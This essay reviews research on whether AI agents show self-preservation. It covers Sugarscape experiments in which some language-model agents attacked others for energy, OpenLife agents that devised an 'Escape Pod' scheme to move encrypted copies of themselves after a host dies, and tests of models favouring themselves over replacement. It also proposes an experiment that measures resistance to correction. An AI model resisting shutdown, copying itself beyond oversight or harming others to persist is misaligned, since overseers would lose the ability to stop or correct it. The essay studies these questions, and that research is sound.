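Cells and bees maintain themselves, but they cannot understand what an overseer intends. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives the results, can at least respond to a written warning that somebody is about to switch it off. Since 2025, several research groups have placed such agents in settings where they must obtain resources to keep running. How much we can learn about biological autonomy from these experiments depends on whether a machine can have it.

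### Whether a machine can produce itself

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no present machine has to keep itself going. He holds that an organism's primary goal is to continue existing because it makes itself, while an algorithm gets its goals from the people who write its instructions and supply its data. This applies even to large language models, whose task may be as general as completing phrases. Jaeger concludes that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves.

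Jaeger also notes that engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA encodes the proteins that read the DNA, and those proteins work only after folding into shape in conditions that the whole cell maintains. He thinks a robot that runs software still differs from a cell in this way, because the program doesn't build the machine that runs it.

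Jaeger concedes that programs can simulate self-production. In some grid-based simulations, patterns build copies of themselves, and in other formal systems the operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he thinks any such simulation would leave out part of what an organism can do, and he notes that present AI systems don't use these methods. If he is right, experiments on present AI cannot show whether biological autonomy leads to resistance, though they could show that resistance has other sources.

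Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that present systems are agents, but they put more weight on learning and choice. They argue that basic agency requires a system to interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction and change its behaviour through experience. They think a bacterium meets these conditions but a language model doesn't, because designers fix the model's objectives and it doesn't adapt during use. They leave open whether a future machine could have basic agency without being conscious.

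Formosa and colleagues hold that full autonomy also requires an agent to examine and revise its own values. They compare present AI systems to people whose values formed under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot criticise. The comparison would fit even better for an agent trained to accept any goal its overseers chose. But this is autonomy as moral philosophers use the term, and a system could maintain itself without it.

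The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks engineers could build a self-producing machine with familiar tools. His *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* describes a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it finds a fault, it orders a new part, checks its compatibility, ejects the old part and installs the replacement. If it has three processors, it can replace one while running on the other two. It also repairs its outer shell, and it has to detect fake parts that would ruin it.

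One objection is that the robot depends on deliveries. Schwitzgebel replies that people depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies can't make. The comparison is inexact because a person turns those nutrients into enzymes and tissue, whereas the robot receives finished parts. He allows for a robot that assembles a leg from three pieces, but factories would still make the pieces.

The robot is also less precarious than a cell. If its power fails, its modules separate but remain usable, so somebody could put it back together. Schwitzgebel's variant is closer to a cell because it works in acid that eats away its shell, and it must keep coating itself with lacquer. Switching that robot off for long enough would destroy it.

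He is arguing about consciousness and doesn't discuss correction, but the check for fake parts affects whether the robot can be corrected. Suppose an overseer tries to change the robot's goals by sending a processor with a new program. If the robot checks only that the processor fits and runs on the right voltage, it will install the processor and the new goals with it. If it also compares the program with those on its other two processors, it will reject the new processor as a fake. The outcome depends on what the designers count as compatible, and the robot doesn't need to care about its survival in either case.

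### Norms that engineers supply

Rafiee and Sutton (2026) think some existing methods go partway toward autonomy. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, they ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. A program that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition. A thermostat-like controller can measure how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, can also evaluate whether a whole course of action turned out well. But engineers choose the target and the reward, so Rafiee and Sutton conclude that autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

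They also suggest that self-maintenance in an artificial agent could mean preserving its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence. Which corrections threaten self-maintenance depends on which of these it includes. Retraining, for example, could destroy an agent's competence without affecting its battery.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes giving machines something like interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The machine would track variables such as its energy and temperature, each with a preferred range. Leaving the range would incur a cost c, which the machine subtracts from its reward for the task:

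reward = task reward − λc

The number λ sets how much the machine's own condition counts. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to a robot but would leave its battery 8 points below the preferred range, with a penalty of 1 per point, multiplied by λ. If λ is 1, the robot gains 2 and makes the delivery. If λ is 2, it would lose 6, so it refuses.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this design may stop success at a task from making up for serious internal damage. The simple version above doesn't, because a delivery worth 20 would still be worth making when λ is 2. Only a penalty that rises without limit would rule that out. An engineer can change λ without rebuilding anything, so the norm is not intrinsic in the sense that matters to theorists of biological autonomy. Candia-Rivera claims only that such a machine would regulate itself, not that anything would matter to it. Its response to being shut down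 would depend on whether shutdown affected any of the variables it tracks.

No existing artificial system clearly meets the biologists' definition of autonomy. The experiments with language models therefore imitate one feature of it, the need to obtain resources, by stopping an agent when its supply runs out.

### The Sugarscape study

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, by replacing those agents with language models. The grid had 30 by 30 squares, and each agent saw only the area around it and remembered its last three steps. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. Reaching food provided 50 units, and reproducing used 150. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and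 take its energy.

The agents' prompt stated that they would die without energy and could kill others to get it, but it included no instruction to survive. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini foraged and reproduced without instructions to do either.

Masumori and Ikegami then tested eight models under scarcity. They placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a second version, they added one sentence to tell each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

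A separate experiment tested whether agents would risk dying to complete a task. The agent had 20 steps to collect treasure to the north. In one condition the route was safe, and in the other it crossed poison, with a warning that stepping on it would soon kill the agent. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents showed each behavior.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Pursued treasure, safe route | Pursued treasure, poison |
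|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models survival-oriented habits of reasoning, which can override a task. GPT-4o's results fit this best, since it usually attacked, and it usually abandoned the treasure when the route was dangerous.

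The other models' behaviour fits less well with a single drive to survive, because models that killed to stay alive should also have refused to die for a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but never turned back from the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed to live. Five of the eight models never attacked, and three always entered the poison.

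The treasure test is the closest the study comes to a correction, because the agent receives an instruction that endangers it. But refusing does not show that an agent values its life above the task, since it may have expected the poison to kill it before it could finish. The three models that always complied moved only about 7 squares north through the poison, roughly half as far as on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them on the way.

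The samples are also small. The percentages and averages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six with the game prompt. If the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks would still split at least that unevenly between the two prompts about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because its aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, not strategic play. The model could also have been choosing behaviour to suit the story in its prompt, since adding a sentence about a game changes that story without changing the agent's energy or prospects.

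### Later experiments with newer models

There seems to be no direct replication of the study with newer models, but several groups have run related experiments. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself cost energy. If T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model produces and S is its size in billions of parameters, each call costs

0.015 × T × √S

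A model with 9 billion parameters would use 180 units to produce 4,000 tokens, and one with 4 billion would use 120. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering questions correctly, and the simulation deactivated any agent that ran out. Another agent could reactivate it with a donation.

Hansen and colleagues ran five small models for 30 rounds. They told the agents that survival was their primary motivation and that they should maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Agents with the group goal donated energy to revive others, and sometimes deactivated themselves by doing so. Since the survival motivation was the same under both goals, the stated goal had a large effect on how agents acted on it. But a donation could reverse deactivation, so giving energy away was closer to accepting a pause than accepting death.

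*TerraLingua* (2026) also makes survival prominent in what the agents read, by showing them how much energy and lifespan they have left. In one log, two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other until one withdrew.

*Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform for running societies of agents over long periods. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports on five simulations, each planned to run for 15 days with ten agents. All the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes but lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival. Emergence AI, the developer, also reports in *EMERGENCE WORLD* that an agent chose to terminate itself.

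One run per model can't show how any of these models usually behaves. Still, a society that dies of neglect is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models learn a strong survival instinct from human writing. The models may instead learn many ways of behaving, and the prompt and the situation may determine which one they show.

### Six agents on a budget

OpenLife, the project that proposed alignment as compatibility between what different systems need to persist, moved the experiment out of simulation. Masumori and colleagues gave six agents internet access and let them run for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini 3.1 Pro, one GPT-5.4 and one a smaller model, Gemma 4. Each agent kept a long-term memory and could edit the files that defined its identity and behavior each time it started.

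Every call to a language model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The first agent, sami, initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it themselves.

The agents started with 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep going. The researchers blame both the agents' design and the internet, where opening an account or taking payment usually requires a human identity. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of sami's essays, the first money any agent had earned without a task from the researchers.

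The agents also did many things that earned no money. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Masumori and colleagues remark that a language model can be competent at solving a problem it is given but much weaker at finding the problems it must solve to persist. This could be due to a lack of skill, a lack of opportunity or the absence of a strong drive, and the project's results don't show which.

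It is also unclear how much of the agents' interest in survival was their own. The software that OpenLife builds on told agents to "not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers removed this instruction and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents' self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged independently, because they made other changes during the run and had no comparison group. Some agents also came across the project's aims and discussed them.

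The researchers saw no attempts to bypass containment, but they report no test of how the agents respond to being stopped or rewritten. They did change the agents' goals by changing their instructions, and nothing suggests that the agents opposed this. But the change gave the agents more freedom, so they had little reason to object.

The agents devised a scheme called Escape Pod, in which the group would confirm that an agent's host machine had died before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues describe it as mutual aid, and it would be useful after a hardware failure. But if the scheme worked and the group couldn't tell a failure from a deliberate shutdown, it could also undo an overseer's decision to shut an agent down permanently, even if no agent resisted at the time.

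OpenLife's agents are precarious only by convention. An agent stops when it runs out of money, but its memory files survive, and anyone willing to pay could restart it. The researchers accept that the agents neither produce nor sustain themselves.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

In tests, some language models have also acted to keep themselves running. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined the evidence for self-preservation in models released up to mid-2025. They rated it "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has significant limitations. They could not rule out that the models were playing a role or following instructions.

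Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to instrumental self-preservation and not to a survival instinct. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, explains why the two are hard to tell apart. Let alive(t) be 1 if the agent is running at step t and 0 if it isn't, let r(t) be its reward from the task at that step, and let γ be a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. An agent that values running for its own sake maximises the expected value of

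Σ γᵗ × alive(t)

and one that values only its task maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × r(t)

If the task gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent runs and nothing otherwise, the two sums are equal and the agents behave identically. They differ once running no longer helps the task. If the task is finished and γ is 0.9, the first agent still values running indefinitely at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the second values it at 0.

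Altman tries to detect the difference from statistical patterns in agents' recorded behavior. His method correctly sorted simple simulated agents whose goals he already knew, but it wrongly flagged 40% of one group of control agents, so it can't yet settle the question for language models.

The third explanation is imitation. Human writing is full of characters who plead for their lives, and a model trained to continue such writing may produce the same behaviour when its prompt resembles the start of such a story. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preserving language in 10 of 12 models, and that adding constraints to prompts reduced it in most. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a model trained on answers that treat its continued operation as valuable produces arguments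 for being kept in service. That experiment shows that training text can produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary models acquired it this way.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more careful comparison by giving the same model the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its possible successor. If the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second, the figures can't explain the difference. The method shows that the model's role affects its advice, but it can't show why. An agent would favour itself in both roles whether it wanted to survive, wanted to carry on with its task, or was imitating an employee defending a job.

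The three explanations call for different remedies. Changing the prompt or the training text might stop imitation, but an agent with an instrumental reason for the behaviour could arrive at that reason again under any prompt. If the behaviour came from the agent's need to maintain itself, changing its task would not remove it either.

### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary an agent's precariousness and its task independently, because in most existing experiments an agent that stops running can no longer do its task either.

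A precarious agent need not have a body. Its skills could sit in a store that decays, with two copies of each skill and a 1% chance every hour that any given copy disappears. While running, the agent would spend some of its time replacing missing copies, and the skill of copying would be among those it had to preserve. While stopped, it could replace nothing. The chance of losing both copies of a skill during a pause of h hours is

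(1 − 0.99ʰ)²

A ten-hour pause would destroy about 1% of the agent's skills, and a hundred-hour pause about 40%. The researchers would keep no backup. A second agent, its robust twin, would do the same amount of copying work, but its skills would never decay.

The correction would also arrive after the task is finished in one version of the experiment and during the task in the other. The researchers could not reward survival directly through the training or the instructions, because they would then only find what they had put in.

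To test for imitation, the researchers would vary what a language-model agent reads independently of whether it is actually precarious. Some precarious agents would read about death and decay, while others would see only neutral codes for the state of their store. Some robust agents would receive false warnings that they were decaying. The researchers could also train simple agents from scratch, with no human text to imitate.

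Each agent would be told of a planned correction and could block it by giving up part of its completed work. Raising the amount it had to give up until it accepted the correction would measure how strongly it resisted. The table shows how the precarious agent should behave if it is acting on a drive to persist, and how it should behave if it is reasoning instrumentally.

| Correction | Drive to persist | Instrumental reasoning |
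|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop, task finished | Pays to block it | Accepts it |
| Permanent stop, but an equally good agent takes over the task | Pays to block it | Accepts it |
| Hundred-hour pause, task finished | Pays to block it | Accepts it |
| New goal that leaves time for copying, old task unfinished | Accepts it | Pays to block it |
| New goal that leaves no time for copying, old task finished | Pays to block it | Accepts it |
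| Redirection to a route that completes the task but destroys the agent | Pays to block it | Accepts it |

If imitation were responsible, the agent's choices would depend on the wording instead. A robust agent that read about death would give something up, and a precarious agent that saw only codes would not.

The comparison with the robust twin tests the biological claim. Suppose that once the task is finished, the precarious agent will give up as many as 6 units to avoid a permanent stop, and its twin will give up only 1. Precariousness would then account for 5 of the 6. If both would give up 6, they would have some drive to persist, but precariousness would not be its source.

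Habit could complicate the result. If blocking pauses always helped the agent with its tasks during training, it might keep blocking them afterwards out of habit alone. Repeating the test would help, because a habit that only put the agent at a disadvantage would probably weaken. If it didn't weaken, it would be hard to distinguish from a drive.

The experiment would also need far more trials than the Sugarscape study had. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which tested groups of four agents at different levels of resources, ran each combination ten times. Two levels of precariousness, two kinds of wording and the six corrections in the table make 24 conditions. With 50 runs of each, testing one model would take 1,200 runs, and the margin of error on the percentage for each condition would still be up to about 14 points either way.

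Jaeger could object that a decaying file only simulates precariousness, since the computer that stores it stays intact. A failure to find a drive would then be weak evidence about organisms, and a fairer test might need something like Schwitzgebel's robot in acid. A positive result would be harder for him to dismiss. If the decaying agent spent resources to keep running after its task was done, though nobody had told it to survive or rewarded it for surviving, and an otherwise identical agent that did not decay spent none, then the need to maintain itself would have produced a drive in software.
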